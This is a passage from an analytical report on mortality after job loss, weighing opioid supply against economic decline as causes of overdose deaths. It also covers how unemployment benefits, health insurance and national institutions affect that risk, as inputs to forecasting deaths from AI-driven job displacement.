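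A second NAFTA study illustrates the same difficulty. In *The Silk Road of Ashes*, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026) found that deaths among people aged 25 to 55 rose by 2.1% in areas with high exposure compared with low, which they scaled up to a 7.3% increase for people who lost their jobs. Keeping to working ages avoids the mismatch above, but their scaling requires that about 29% of people that age lost a job because of NAFTA. In the other NAFTA study, employment in the most exposed areas fell by about 1.3 points relative to the least exposed, or about 13% of workers displaced by that study's conversion. Applying 13% to the same 2.1% rise in deaths would give an increase of about 16% for people who lost their jobs, assuming that the two studies' exposed areas are comparable.

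Suicides after mass layoffs are a partial exception, because one study of places reports deaths per laid-off worker. *The effect of job loss and unemployment duration on suicide risk* (Classen and Dunn, 2012) combined monthly suicide counts for US states from 1996 to 2005 with data on how many people lost jobs in mass layoffs and how long the unemployed had been out of work. The newsletter *Schooling in Socialist America* quotes its main result as one additional suicide for every 4,200 men who became unemployed in a mass layoff. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks, whatever the reason, had no relationship with suicide.

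This is 2.4 suicides per 10,000 laid-off men. Danish plant closures added about 5 per 10,000 displaced men over four years, which is of the same order. But the American figure comes from state totals, which can include suicides by relatives and by colleagues who kept their jobs, so adding it to the Danish one would count some deaths twice.

The same applies to deaths from all causes. If r is 15% in the area with 100,000 residents, the displaced workers account for 2.4 of the 13 extra deaths each year, and the spillover accounts for the other 10.6. A forecaster who adds the worker-level and place-level totals gets 15.4, which is 18% too high. One who uses only the worker-level estimate gets 2.4 and misses about four-fifths of the deaths. For this kind of shock, ignoring the spillover is a much bigger mistake than double counting. But the spillover estimate comes from lost factory jobs, and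 the Great Recession results suggest that the spillover could be negative for other jobs.

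## How much of the rise in overdose deaths came from the supply of opioids?

Most of the rise probably came from opioids becoming easier to get and more lethal, rather than from the loss of work. The best evidence for this comes from five US states whose prescription rules kept most early OxyContin marketing out. Overdose deaths grew much more slowly there than elsewhere for the next 20 years. Economists who directly measured the effect of local economic decline on overdose deaths found a small effect or none. These findings undermine forecasts that take overdose numbers from studies of trade and plant closures. They weaken the estimates for displaced workers much less, because most of those workers' extra deaths had other causes.

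### The states that OxyContin mostly missed

In January 1996 the drug company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release pill containing oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue promoted it to family doctors for long-lasting pain and claimed that the slow release made abuse less likely. But crushing the pill released the whole dose at once. Because the launch was nationwide, comparing the country before and after 1996 can't separate OxyContin's effect from everything else that changed.

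*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem using company documents from lawsuits against Purdue. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had "triplicate" programs, which required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on a state-issued form with three copies, one of which went to a state monitoring agency. Researchers who ran focus groups for Purdue reported that doctors in these states did not want the paperwork or the scrutiny, and they recommended promoting OxyContin only in other states. The five states had adopted their programs between 1939 and 1982, so they were not a response to the later rise in overdoses.

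Alpert and colleagues compared the growth of overdose deaths in the two groups of states:

overdose death rate = state effect + year effect + δ × (no triplicate program, 1996 or later)

The state and year effects work as they do in Ruhm's study of unemployment, and δ is the extra growth since 1991–95 in the states without a triplicate program. In 2000, those states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states.

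| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 a year (δ) | Increase over the expected rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–10 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–17 | 7.8 | 76% |

Before the launch, overdose death rates had followed similar trends in both groups and were higher in the triplicate states.

Alpert and colleagues calculate that states without triplicate programs would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had adopted them before OxyContin's launch. They estimate that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in the overdose death rate since 1996. The 34% is a share of all overdose deaths in those states, including those that would have happened at 1995 rates, while the 79% is a share of the growth. The 79% is also less certain, because it requires extrapolating from states with little OxyContin to a country with none.

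### Could something else about those five states explain it?

Five states is a small group, and four of them are among the largest in the country. Alpert and colleagues therefore looked for other differences that could have produced the result.

Indiana and Michigan had ended their own triplicate programs in 1994, two years before the launch. Overdose deaths there grew almost exactly as they did in states that had never had a program. This suggests that the five states were protected by Purdue's decision about where to sell, rather than by cautious prescribing habits left behind by the rules.

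Another opioid, hydrocodone, was mostly exempt from the triplicate forms, and shipments of it per person were nearly identical in the two groups of states throughout the period. If people in the triplicate states had wanted fewer painkillers, they should have used less hydrocodone too. Cocaine deaths in the two groups did not diverge after 1996 as overdose deaths did.

Alpert and colleagues also assigned triplicate status at random to groups of five other states and repeated the analysis. None of these groups had overdose growth as low as the real triplicate states in all three periods. The result also held when they compared the largest triplicate states with the four largest others, allowed each region its own trend, or controlled for unemployment and local economic shocks.

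Suicide rates (excluding overdoses) were already rising faster in the states without triplicate programs before 1996, and kept doing so afterward. Something other than OxyContin was therefore getting worse in those states, and it may also have added to overdose deaths. But of the two trends, only the one in overdoses changed direction around 1996.

### From pills to heroin to fentanyl

In 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin pill with one that was harder to abuse. Many people dependent on the old version switched to heroin. Earlier studies by members of the same team found that heroin deaths grew faster after 2010 in states where more people had misused OxyContin. Dealers later began mixing heroin with fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, and fentanyl deaths also grew faster in those states.

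The triplicate comparison shows a similar sequence. Until 2010, the two groups of states differed only in deaths from prescription opioids. A gap in heroin deaths then opened, though it was not statistically significant, and a sharp gap in deaths from synthetic opioids appeared in 2014. By 2017, overdose deaths per 100,000 had risen by 11.3 more in the states without triplicate programs than in the states with them, and much of that difference came from drugs that Purdue never sold.

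A large supply of an addictive drug creates demand that outlasts the supply, so making one opioid harder to abuse can push people toward a deadlier one. In *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic*, Ruhm (2018) therefore warns that "supply" and "demand" need to be used carefully when the product is addictive.

Ruhm also used the shift from prescription painkillers to illegal drugs around 2010 as a test. Men and younger adults are more likely than women and older adults to use illegal drugs, but the differences are much smaller for prescription painkillers. If the type of drug available determines who dies, the mix of victims should have changed with the shift, and it did. The share of drug deaths among people aged 20 to 39 fell by about half a percentage point a year until 2010, then rose by almost 0.9 points a year. Anyone attributing this to economic despair would have to explain why despair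 moved to younger people just as the drugs changed.

### How much does local economic decline explain?

Ruhm compared 3,098 counties between 1999 and 2015, when the national death rate from drugs rose from 6.0 to 16.3 per 100,000. He combined five measures of a county's economy: unemployment, poverty, median income, house prices and exposure to Chinese imports. Drug deaths rose more where the economy got worse. Before he adjusted for other factors, economic change accounted for 33% of the rise by his measure. After he controlled for county characteristics such as age, sex, race, education and the share of residents born abroad, it accounted for 5% or 9%, depending on how he handled changes in those characteristics.

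Ruhm calculates these percentages by dividing the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation worsening in the economy by the standard deviation of counties' growth in drug deaths. They describe how closely differences between counties followed their economies, not a share of the national rise. A county whose economy worsened by one standard deviation more than average had 2.95 extra drug deaths per 100,000 without the controls, and 0.43 or 0.79 with them. The national rise was 10.3 per 100,000, so with the controls, such a county's rise in drug deaths was perhaps 4–8% larger than average.

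Even that estimate may be too high. When Ruhm assumed that unmeasured differences between counties mattered half as much as the measured ones, the estimated effect fell below zero in every version. He concedes that the assumptions behind this calculation are somewhat arbitrary. He also points to New Hampshire and Massachusetts, which ranked first and fourth among states for opioid death rates in 2014 despite their healthy economies. In rural counties, economic change accounted for 0–3% of the rise by his measure.

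Ruhm's estimates could also be too low. Most of the drop from 33% comes from controlling for race, sex and the share of foreign-born residents. Doctors prescribed more opioids to white patients, so a county's racial mix partly measures its exposure to the drugs. But white people without degrees are also the group Case and Deaton wrote about. If economic decline harms them more than others, controlling for race removes part of the effect Ruhm was trying to measure. Comparing counties also can't detect a decline that affected the whole country, such as the slow loss of good jobs for less educated workers in Case and Deaton's account.

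One of Ruhm's results conflicts with the trade studies. Exposure to Chinese imports was the only one of his five measures without a clear relationship to drug deaths even before he added controls, whereas Pierce and Schott found more overdoses in counties exposed to Chinese competition. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Pierce and Schott measured exposure by the risk of tariff increases that Congress removed in 2000, and Ruhm measured it by the growth of imports. Still, the link between imports and overdoses isn't settled.

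In a 2021 review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, David Cutler and Edward Glaeser argued that changes in supply were the main cause of the rise in opioid deaths, because physical pain and despair had risen far less than deaths had.

### Short slumps, and causation in the other direction

Ruhm's estimates cover changes over 16 years. For shorter periods, he cites a 2017 paper by Hollingsworth, Ruhm and Simon, who found that a one-point rise in a county's unemployment rate goes with a 3.6% rise in its opioid death rate and a 7.0% rise in emergency visits involving opioids. If that effect compounds, a five-point rise in unemployment would raise opioid deaths by about 19%. Deaths involving heroin and synthetic opioids alone rose sixfold between 1999 and 2015, so a slump of that size could explain only a small part of the epidemic.

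That 3.6% represents more deaths when the drugs are more dangerous. Roughly 8,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 1999, and 3.6% of that is about 290. In 2017 the number was 47,600, and 3.6% of that is about 1,700.

Opioids can also affect employment. Someone who becomes addicted may lose a job or stop looking for one, and Ruhm cites three studies that found rising opioid use hurt local labor markets. If so, some of the link between bad economies and overdoses comes from opioid use reducing employment, and Ruhm's estimates would overstate the effect of the economy. But Currie, Jin and Schnell (2018), according to Ruhm, found that opioids were associated with slightly higher employment among women and made no difference among men. Pain relief may have allowed some women to keep working.

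Reverse causation, where addiction leads to job loss, is a bigger problem for studies that start from local unemployment rates than for those that start from an outside shock. For example, addiction in a county in 2005 can't have changed the tariffs that Congress set in 1930, but it could have had some influence on which plant a company closed, though the car-plant study gives reasons to doubt this.

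### Do lost jobs make a drug supply more deadly?

Defenders of the economic explanation reply that supply alone can't explain the deaths, because there must also be demand for the drugs. Monnat (2017) writes that deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide often come from "depression, hopelessness, and chronic pain". On this view, cheap opioids do the most damage where people have already lost work and the status that came with it. The car-plant study fits this view, because opioid deaths rose by 85% near closed plants at a time when opioids were plentiful everywhere. *Is the opioid overdose crisis a story of supply or demand?*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, concludes that the answer depends on where you look.

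If economic decline and a deadlier opioid supply multiply each other's effects, their shares of the extra deaths can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a town has 100 overdose deaths a year. Economic decline raises the number of people using opioids by 20%, and a deadlier supply makes each user five times as likely to die, so deaths rise to 600. Without the change in supply they would have risen only to 120, so supply accounts for 480 of the 500 extra deaths, or 96%. Without the economic decline they would have risen to 500, so the decline accounts for 100, or 20%. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to 116%. So the 79% that Alpert and colleagues attribute to OxyContin doesn't mean that everything else accounts for only 21%.

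It is plausible that lost work and drug supply reinforce each other, but no one has measured this. A direct test would check whether job losses caused more overdoses in states with a lot of OxyContin than in the triplicate states. Alpert and colleagues used economic shocks only as a control, to make sure the shocks didn't explain the gap between the two groups of states.

The Center for Retirement Research's *What's Causing the Epidemic in Drug-Related Deaths among Whites?* summarizes a study in which people who moved to a county with a 20% higher rate of opioid abuse became 6% more likely to abuse opioids. Place therefore explains about 30% of the gap between counties, and differences between their residents explain the rest. But "place" here includes both the local economy and the local doctors and dealers, and movers bring any addiction or past job loss with them, so the 30% doesn't separate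 the effect of supply from that of despair.

### Overdose deaths fell after 2023, but not because of jobs

The recent fall in overdose deaths is a new test of the role of supply. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024 in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026). The 2025 estimate is from EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026), and the latest estimate is from Dasgupta's *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (2026).

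| Period | US overdose deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 105,007 |
| 2024 | 79,384 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 69,973 |
| 12 months to April 2026 (provisional) | 66,937 |

The provisional figures are slightly higher than the final ones. The provisional total for 2024 was 81,313, so on provisional figures for both years, deaths fell 14% in 2025. Deaths have fallen by about 40% from the highest 12-month total, 112,418 in August 2023.

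The job market did not improve over that time. Unemployment averaged 3.6% in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and rose again in 2025. Based on Hollingsworth, Ruhm and Simon's estimate, the rise in 2024 should have increased opioid deaths by a little over 1%. Instead, overdose deaths fell by 24%. Unemployment is only a crude measure of the decline that Case and Deaton describe, but that decline takes generations and couldn't have reversed so quickly.

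Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker. Synthetic opioids killed 76,000 Americans in 2023, and the yearly rate had dropped by more than a third by the end of 2024. Bloomberg reports in *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) that the researchers think the likely cause was tighter Chinese control of the chemicals used to make the drug, and that they saw the effects across North America.

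Regional differences suggest that potency played a large role. In the Northeast, Midwest and South, the CDC report found that the concentration of fentanyl in the urine of people in addiction treatment fell by 34–65% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. In the West it fell by 59% up to late 2024 and then more than tripled, ending about 50% above its starting level. Over roughly the same period, western deaths shifted from counterfeit pills toward powder, which is usually stronger, and overdose deaths began rising in several western states. The urine samples come from patients at one laboratory company, not from the people who died, so they measure the street supply only indirectly.

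A fentanyl shortage that began in mid-2023 can't fully explain the decline in overdose deaths, because many states were past their peak by then. Dasgupta counts 8 states whose overdose death rates peaked in 2020, 17 in 2021 and 20 more before mid-2023. He cites an estimate that pandemic-related factors could account for up to 49% of the increase in 2020. Homicides are also on course to fall by 46% from their 2022 peak, which a fentanyl shortage would not obviously explain. Both patterns suggest that some of the decline in overdose deaths was a recovery from the pandemic's disruption.

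Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* discusses possible causes of the decline, including wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and buprenorphine, which treats addiction. Another is that fewer people at high risk remain because so many have already died. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, notes that the CDC has not estimated how much each factor contributed. Researchers disagree about the relative importance of these causes, but an improving job market is not among the main candidates.

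The fall shows that deaths among drug users can change by tens of thousands a year for reasons unrelated to work. It doesn't refute the claim that despair created many of those users. Trends also varied locally. Jennings found that in the year to March 2026, deaths fell in 842 counties and rose in 430. A study of a local wave of job losses in those years could therefore find a large effect in either direction by chance, unless it measured the local drug supply.

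### Suicide and alcohol

Drug supply explains the other deaths of despair, those from suicide and alcohol, much less well. By Ruhm's count, from 1999 to 2015 the drug death rate rose by 170%, the rate of non-drug suicides by 30%, and the rate of deaths from alcoholic liver disease by about half. Suicide and alcohol account for about a third of the combined increase in deaths per 100,000.

In the triplicate comparison, the trends in suicides and alcohol deaths did not change when OxyContin arrived. This strengthens the case that OxyContin raised overdose deaths, because a general rise in despair should have affected suicides and alcohol deaths too. The rise in those deaths therefore needs another explanation. Local economic decline isn't an obvious candidate, since Ruhm found that, with controls, his economic measures accounted for between −3% and 3% of the growth in overdose, suicide and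 alcohol deaths combined.

A forecaster should therefore avoid applying a trend in "deaths of despair" as a single figure, because most of its growth reflects the drug market. The studies of displaced workers give separate estimates for suicide, which don't depend on the American opioid supply. About a tenth of the drug deaths in 2015 were recorded as intentional on death certificates, so adding all suicides to all overdoses counts those people twice.

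### What survives of the earlier estimates

The supply of opioids explains little of the Pennsylvania estimate, because the displaced men's death rates roughly doubled soon after they lost their jobs, years before OxyContin existed. Even in 2000–06, when prescription opioids were spreading, displaced men had 164 more deaths per 100,000 a year than other men. Overdoses could explain only a small part of that gap, since the average overdose death rate in states without triplicate programs, including Pennsylvania, was 12.3 per 100,000 over 1996–2017.

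The supply of opioids also doesn't explain most of the NAFTA estimate. The estimate held up after an adjustment for early OxyContin marketing, and about half of the extra deaths were among people aged 65 and over, who rarely die of overdoses.

The estimates linking overdose deaths to Chinese competition and car-plant closures are only partly supported. Pierce and Schott still found some increase when they compared only counties in the same state, which triplicate rules can't explain because they applied to whole states. But that estimate was imprecise. Ruhm's controls removed 73–85% of the raw link between local economies and drug deaths. Pierce and Schott, like Venkataramani and colleagues, had already compared similar places, so that reduction shouldn't be applied directly to their estimates, but it shows how much of a simple comparison can come from confounding.

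Even if these percentage effects are right, converting them into a number of deaths requires an assumption about the drug supply. Pierce and Schott's estimate amounts to an increase of about half in the overdose death rate. If that percentage is the same whatever the supply, which no study has tested, it adds 3 deaths per 100,000 a year at the 1999 rate of 6.0, about 16 at the 2023 rate of 31.1, and about 10 at the rate of 19.5 in the year to April 2026. The same job losses would then cause about five times as many overdose deaths with the drug supply of 2023 as with that of 1999.

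A forecast of overdose deaths from AI displacement therefore has to state the overdose death rate it assumes for each year. The latest rate is a reasonable starting point, but it had fallen by more than a third in under three years, and fentanyl in the West had become stronger again by 2026. The forecast should also be run with much higher and much lower rates, because the resulting range may well be wider than any uncertainty about the effect of job loss.

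## How much do unemployment benefits, health insurance and national institutions change the risk?

Unemployment benefits, health insurance and national institutions probably change the risk moderately, but the evidence is much better for suicides and injuries than for deaths from all causes. More generous unemployment benefits seem to prevent some violent and accidental deaths soon after a layoff. But laid-off men still die at higher rates in Denmark, where health care is universal and lost earnings mostly recover. Comparing countries can't show how much institutions protect people, because countries also differ in how cheap and available drugs and alcohol are.

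### Benefits and suicide in the United States

American states set their own maximum weekly unemployment benefit, which in 2010 ranged from $200 in Alabama to $721 in Massachusetts. Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026), in *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, tested whether higher benefits prevent deaths after mass layoffs. They tracked suicides and overdoses among people aged 25 to 54, by county and quarter, from 1995 to 2010. A mass layoff in their data is an event in which at least 50 people from one workplace claimed benefits within five weeks. In simplified form, their equation is:

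suicide rate = a × layoff + b × layoff × benefit + c × benefit + county, state-by-year and quarter effects

Here "layoff" is 1 if the county had a mass layoff in the previous quarter, and "benefit" is the state's maximum weekly benefit in hundreds of dollars. The estimate of a is 0.23 suicides per 100,000 people (standard error 0.08), and the estimate of b is −0.06 (standard error 0.02). The average quarterly rate is 3.8 per 100,000, so a mass layoff raises suicides by 6%, and each extra $100 of maximum weekly benefit offsets about 27% of that rise.

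The 6% is based on a, which, as the equation is written, is the effect of a layoff in a state that pays no benefits. No such state exists. Hill and colleagues describe a this way when they calculate costs, but elsewhere they treat it as the effect of an ordinary layoff. At the average maximum benefit of $356, the estimated effect is 0.23 − 0.06 × 3.56, or about 0.02, which is less than 1% of the suicide rate. The published coefficients are rounded, so the unrounded result could be anywhere from zero to 0.04.

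A rough check supports the smaller figure. In an average quarter, mass layoffs put about 94 of every 100,000 residents out of work. If all the extra suicides were among those workers, an effect of 0.02 would mean about 2 suicides per 10,000 laid-off workers, close to the 2.4 that Classen and Dunn found, while an effect of 0.23 would mean 24. Both figures are somewhat too high because the average of 94 includes quarters without layoffs. The equation is also hard to believe above a maximum benefit of about $383, where it implies that layoffs prevent suicides.

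Both the rise in suicides and the offsetting effect of benefits appeared only in the quarter right after the layoff. They were clearest among white men and among people aged 45 to 54. Hill and colleagues found no effect on overdose deaths from either layoffs or benefits. *Unemployment Insurance and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Wu and Evangelist, 2022) had used yearly data and reported that benefits weaken the link between layoffs and opioid deaths. Hill and colleagues got a similar result, but it disappeared when they controlled for everything that changed across a state in a given year.

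Suicides are a small share of the deaths that follow displacement. In Denmark, they were about 5 of the 36 extra deaths per 10,000 men in the first four years after displacement. If benefits prevented 27% of those suicides and no other deaths, the number of extra deaths would fall by about 4%.

### Benefits and deaths in Brazil

Brazilian records allow a more direct test because they show which workers were eligible for benefits and which died. Amorim, Britto and colleagues (2024), in *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health*, first measured the harm from job loss itself. They studied workers who lost formal jobs between 2006 and 2014 at firms that dismissed more than a third of their staff in a year. They matched each to a worker of the same sex and birth year, with similar tenure and pay, at a firm without mass layoffs.

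Men's risk of dying was 54% higher in the first year after the layoff and 23% higher on average over eight years. Their emergency admissions to public hospitals rose by 33% over four years. Women had no measurable increase in deaths or admissions, although they lost a similar share of their pay (39%, compared with 36% for men). College-educated men, about 7% of the displaced men, also had no increase in deaths.

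To check for selection, Amorim and colleagues also compared everyone who worked at these firms two years before the layoff with similar workers elsewhere, much as Sullivan and von Wachter did in Pennsylvania. The two groups' death rates followed the same path until the layoff.

The 23% increase amounts to 2.4 extra deaths per 10,000 men a year. That figure is too low because only 64% of the death records contained enough detail to identify one person. If the unmatched deaths are similar to the rest, the real number is closer to 4, and the 23% is unaffected.

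Accidents and violence caused 62% of the extra deaths. Deaths from assault rose by 34% and traffic deaths by 30%, but suicides did not measurably increase. In Denmark and Finland, most of the extra deaths were from heart disease and stroke.

Amorim and colleagues tested the effect of unemployment benefits using a Brazilian rule that lets people who have claimed before claim again only if their two layoffs are at least 16 months apart. They compared men laid off up to 60 days after the 16-month mark with men laid off up to 60 days before it, because a small difference in the date of a layoff should have nothing to do with health. Men just past the mark were 58 percentage points more likely to receive benefits, which replace about 80% of pay for three to five months.

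Over the next year, deaths from accidents and violence were 24% lower among the men past the limit, though this is significant only at the 10% level. Deaths from other causes were 7% higher, a difference well within chance. Overall, deaths were 13% lower, with a rough 95% interval from 36% lower to 10% higher. Benefits may therefore prevent a worthwhile share of deaths, but even 800,000-plus observations are too few to confirm this.

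The result for hospital admissions is stronger but applies to fewer men. Among men aged 35 and over, eligibility for unemployment benefits cut admissions for injuries by 60%, enough to cancel the rise that job loss causes. Among younger men, eligibility raised these admissions by an estimated 23%, but the effect was not statistically significant. For all ages together, the estimated effect was close to zero. Admissions for illness didn't change at any age.

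### Where better benefits did little

Austria gives unemployed people 39 weeks of benefits instead of 30 if they are 40 or older and have worked long enough. Ahammer and Packham, in *Effects of Unemployment Insurance Duration on Mental and Physical Health*, compared workers in one Austrian state who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 40. In the journal version, women entitled to 39 weeks were 0.5 percentage points (50%) less likely to get an opioid prescription and 0.9 points (11%) less likely to get an antidepressant. For men, the extra weeks made little difference to health. According to Hill and colleagues, the Austrian data showed no significant effect on deaths.

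The longer entitlement therefore helped women, whose death rates don't rise after displacement in most European studies, but not men, whose rates do rise. The change was also small in practice, since nine more weeks of entitlement kept people out of work for only four more days on average.

Sweden caps its daily unemployment benefit, so above a certain wage the benefit stops rising with salary. If benefits affect health, the relationship between wages and health care use should bend at that point. Päällysaho (2026), in *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Healthcare Use*, looked for such a bend in about 340,000 spells of unemployment between 2005 and 2014 and found none. Each extra krona of benefit changed spending on hospital care, specialists and prescriptions by no more than 0.08 kronor in either direction. The records leave out visits to family doctors. Higher benefits could also have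 had two effects that cancelled out, with less stress reducing the need for care and extra money increasing demand for it.

These Austrian and Swedish results show what happens when a fairly generous benefit becomes slightly more generous. They provide little evidence about a country with almost no benefits, or about a policy that replaced most of people's pay for years.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Unemployment benefits linked to lower mortality rates over 10 years* reports that unemployed people in Canada who received benefits were less likely to die than those who did not. But people usually need a steady work record to qualify, and people with such records tend to be healthier, so the difference could exist even if the benefits had no effect on mortality.

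### Health insurance

Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and can lose it if they lose their job. Kuka (2018), in *Quantifying the Benefits of Social Insurance*, found that when US states raised unemployment benefits, more people had health insurance and used it. When unemployment was high, higher benefits also led people to rate their own health as better. She did not find changes in risky behavior.

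Better evidence that insurance prevents deaths comes from the expansion of Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Sarah Miller, Norman Johnson and Laura Wherry estimated that the expansion lowered yearly deaths by about 9% among poor adults aged 55 to 64. Those adults were older and poorer than most displaced workers, so the 9% can't be applied directly to displaced workers, but it suggests that losing coverage could account for some of the increase in mortality after job loss in the US.

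Losing health coverage can't be the main reason that displaced workers die sooner in countries with public health care. Displaced men in northern Europe had higher death rates even though they kept their access to care. In Brazil, which has free public hospitals, Amorim and colleagues estimated that the loss of private insurance explained only about 8% of the rise in men's hospital admissions after job loss.

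### How far earnings fall in different countries

Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied the same method to records from seven European countries. They studied workers aged 50 or under who had worked for the same employer for at least three years, at workplaces with 50 or more staff that shrank by at least 30%.

| Country | Fall in earnings after 1 year | Fall in earnings after 5 years | Rise in the chance of having no job after 5 years |
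| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, Sweden | About 20% | About 10% | About 5 points |
| France | Close to Scandinavia | Close to Scandinavia | About 5 points |
| Austria | In between | In between | About 9 points |
| Italy, Spain, Portugal | About 40% | About 30% | About 20 points |

Much of the gap in earnings losses between countries comes from people in southern Europe who never return to work. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, from the Finnish research institute VATT, attributes the smaller losses to training and job-search programs. But the comparison covers only seven countries, and many other differences between them could also explain the smaller losses.

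One way to estimate deaths from these earnings losses is to use the link between pay and mortality in Pennsylvania, where workers with 10% more pay had about a 5% lower risk of death. If pay caused all of that difference, the 20-point gap in earnings losses between Scandinavia and southern Europe would make the long-run increase in mortality about 10 points larger in southern Europe. With the weaker relationship that Sullivan and von Wachter found between groups of workers, it would be 5 or 6 points larger. The main register studies of displaced workers' deaths come from northern Europe, so they don't show whether the increase is larger in southern Europe.

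Bertheau and colleagues also show why comparing countries using separate studies is risky. Published estimates of the earnings loss in France range from 16% to 36%, and requiring the comparison workers to stay with one employer can double the estimated loss. No one has produced a similar common method for deaths, so differences between countries' death estimates are probably due partly to differences in method.

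### Does a strong welfare state remove the risk?

Strong protection did not remove the risk in Denmark. The country has universal health care and some of the smallest earnings losses after job loss in Europe, but displaced men still had a 36% higher death rate over four years.

Mortality after job loss at first rose less in Denmark than in Pennsylvania. The yearly Pennsylvania estimates average an increase of about 55% over the first four years when older men are included, and about 90% when they are excluded. By these estimates, the Danish increase was roughly 40–65% as large. After the tenth year the gap mostly closes, with increases of 7–8% in Denmark and 7–14% in Pennsylvania.

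Institutions may explain the difference in the early years, but the Pennsylvania men also had longer tenure and lost their jobs in a severe slump. The Pennsylvania estimates may also include some false early effects that the Danish design avoids. Brazil doesn't fit a simple ranking by generosity either. Its displaced men lost far more pay than Danish workers, yet their death rate rose by 54% in the first year, compared with 84% in Denmark. The Brazilian men were about 30 on average and had short tenure, so the two groups aren't closely comparable, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that r can be estimated from the strength of a country's safety net.

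### Lost factory jobs without an overdose wave

Britain, France and Sweden lost large numbers of factory jobs from the 1970s on, but none of them had an overdose wave on the American scale. The reason may be that their institutions protected people, or that their doctors and dealers never supplied opioids as American ones did.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) found that deaths from drugs and alcohol were 10.5% higher in US areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers), while suicides did not change. It found no effect of robots on German workers' mental health. Gihleb and colleagues think this is likely because robots did not cause disruptive job losses in Germany, where people already working in factories mostly kept their jobs and young people entered services instead. If so, the German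 result provides little evidence about what protects people once they are displaced. It also comes from surveys of living workers, not death records.

The evidence from trade has the same problem. Germany's exports to Eastern Europe grew along with its imports, and Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum estimated that this trade added jobs overall. In Britain, where competition from imports did more damage, Colantone, Crinò and Ogliari found that it worsened workers' mental health, but they did not study deaths.

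Separating the effects of institutions from those of drug supply requires comparing most of the United States with places that share only one of the two. Canada has universal health insurance but shares North America's fentanyl supply. Its public health agency counted roughly 8,000 opioid deaths in 2023, about 20 per 100,000 people, which is not far below the American rate. The five US triplicate states had American health insurance and job losses, but their overdose deaths rose much more slowly.

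Europe did not entirely avoid high rates of drug deaths. In 2020 Scotland's rate was about 25 per 100,000, close to the American rate, despite free health care. Scotland had lost much of its heavy industry and also had a large market in heroin and street tranquilizers, so both job loss and drug supply could help explain the deaths.

Ahammer and Packham note that Austria led the world in morphine use per person, yet its drug death rate was 3.7 per 100,000, less than a quarter of the US rate in 2015. Austrian doctors prescribe much of that morphine, under supervision, to people being treated for addiction. So the amount of opioids in a country isn't what matters most for overdoses. National institutions can matter a great deal, but the most important seem to be the rules on selling and prescribing drugs and the treatment of addiction, rather than unemployment benefits.

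### Russia after communism

In a 2022 review for the *Annual Review of Sociology*, Lawrence King, Gábor Scheiring and Elias Nosrati compared American deaths of despair with an earlier crisis in Eastern Europe. They emphasize economic upheaval and the failure of institutions to cushion it. In Russia, deaths rose by about 40% between 1990 and 1994, and men's life expectancy fell by about six years.

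Stuckler, King and McKee argued in 2009 that rapid privatization raised death rates in post-communist countries. They found that death rates among working-age men rose by 12.8% where governments had privatized at least a quarter of large state firms within two years. The rise was not apparent in countries where many people belonged to churches, unions or other organizations, which is consistent with social ties protecting people.

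John Earle and Scott Gehlbach then reanalyzed the data. The result disappeared when they recalculated the measure of privatization, allowed a short delay before it affected deaths, or let each country have its own mortality trend. They also found no relationship between privatization and deaths across Russian regions. Later work by Azarova and colleagues found higher death rates among working-age men in Russian factory towns that privatized quickly, so the question remains disputed.

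The rival explanation is alcohol. Between 1985 and 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol sales, and deaths fell. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller compared Russian regions and concluded that the end of this campaign explains a large share of the later crisis. On their account, cheap alcohol returned as the economy collapsed, and some men whose deaths the campaign had postponed then died. The deaths were concentrated among working-age men and drinking-related causes, as this account predicts. But stress from economic collapse could also have increased drinking, so the two causes may have reinforced each other, as lost work and opioid supply may have done in America.

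Even if economic collapse caused most of the deaths, they are a poor guide to r, because deaths did not follow unemployment across Russia and Poland. Russian firms kept many workers on while paying them late or hardly at all, and unemployment was still only around 8% in 1994. Poland's unemployment rate reached about 16% in 1993, when its death rate was already falling.

### What a forecaster can adjust for

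The safest adjustment is to use an estimate from a country with similar institutions. For a country with strong protection, that means an increase in mortality of about 36% over the first four years, as in Denmark. For the United States, a forecaster could use 55% or more, as in Pennsylvania. The Danish estimate already includes the effect of the Danish welfare state, so reducing it further for good benefits would count that effect twice.

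There is little basis for adjusting the risk beyond the first decade unless the forecaster expects much larger earnings losses. In that case, a reasonable sensitivity test is to add 5 to 10 percentage points to the long-run increase in mortality for every 20 percentage points of lost earnings, though this assumes that pay affects health directly.

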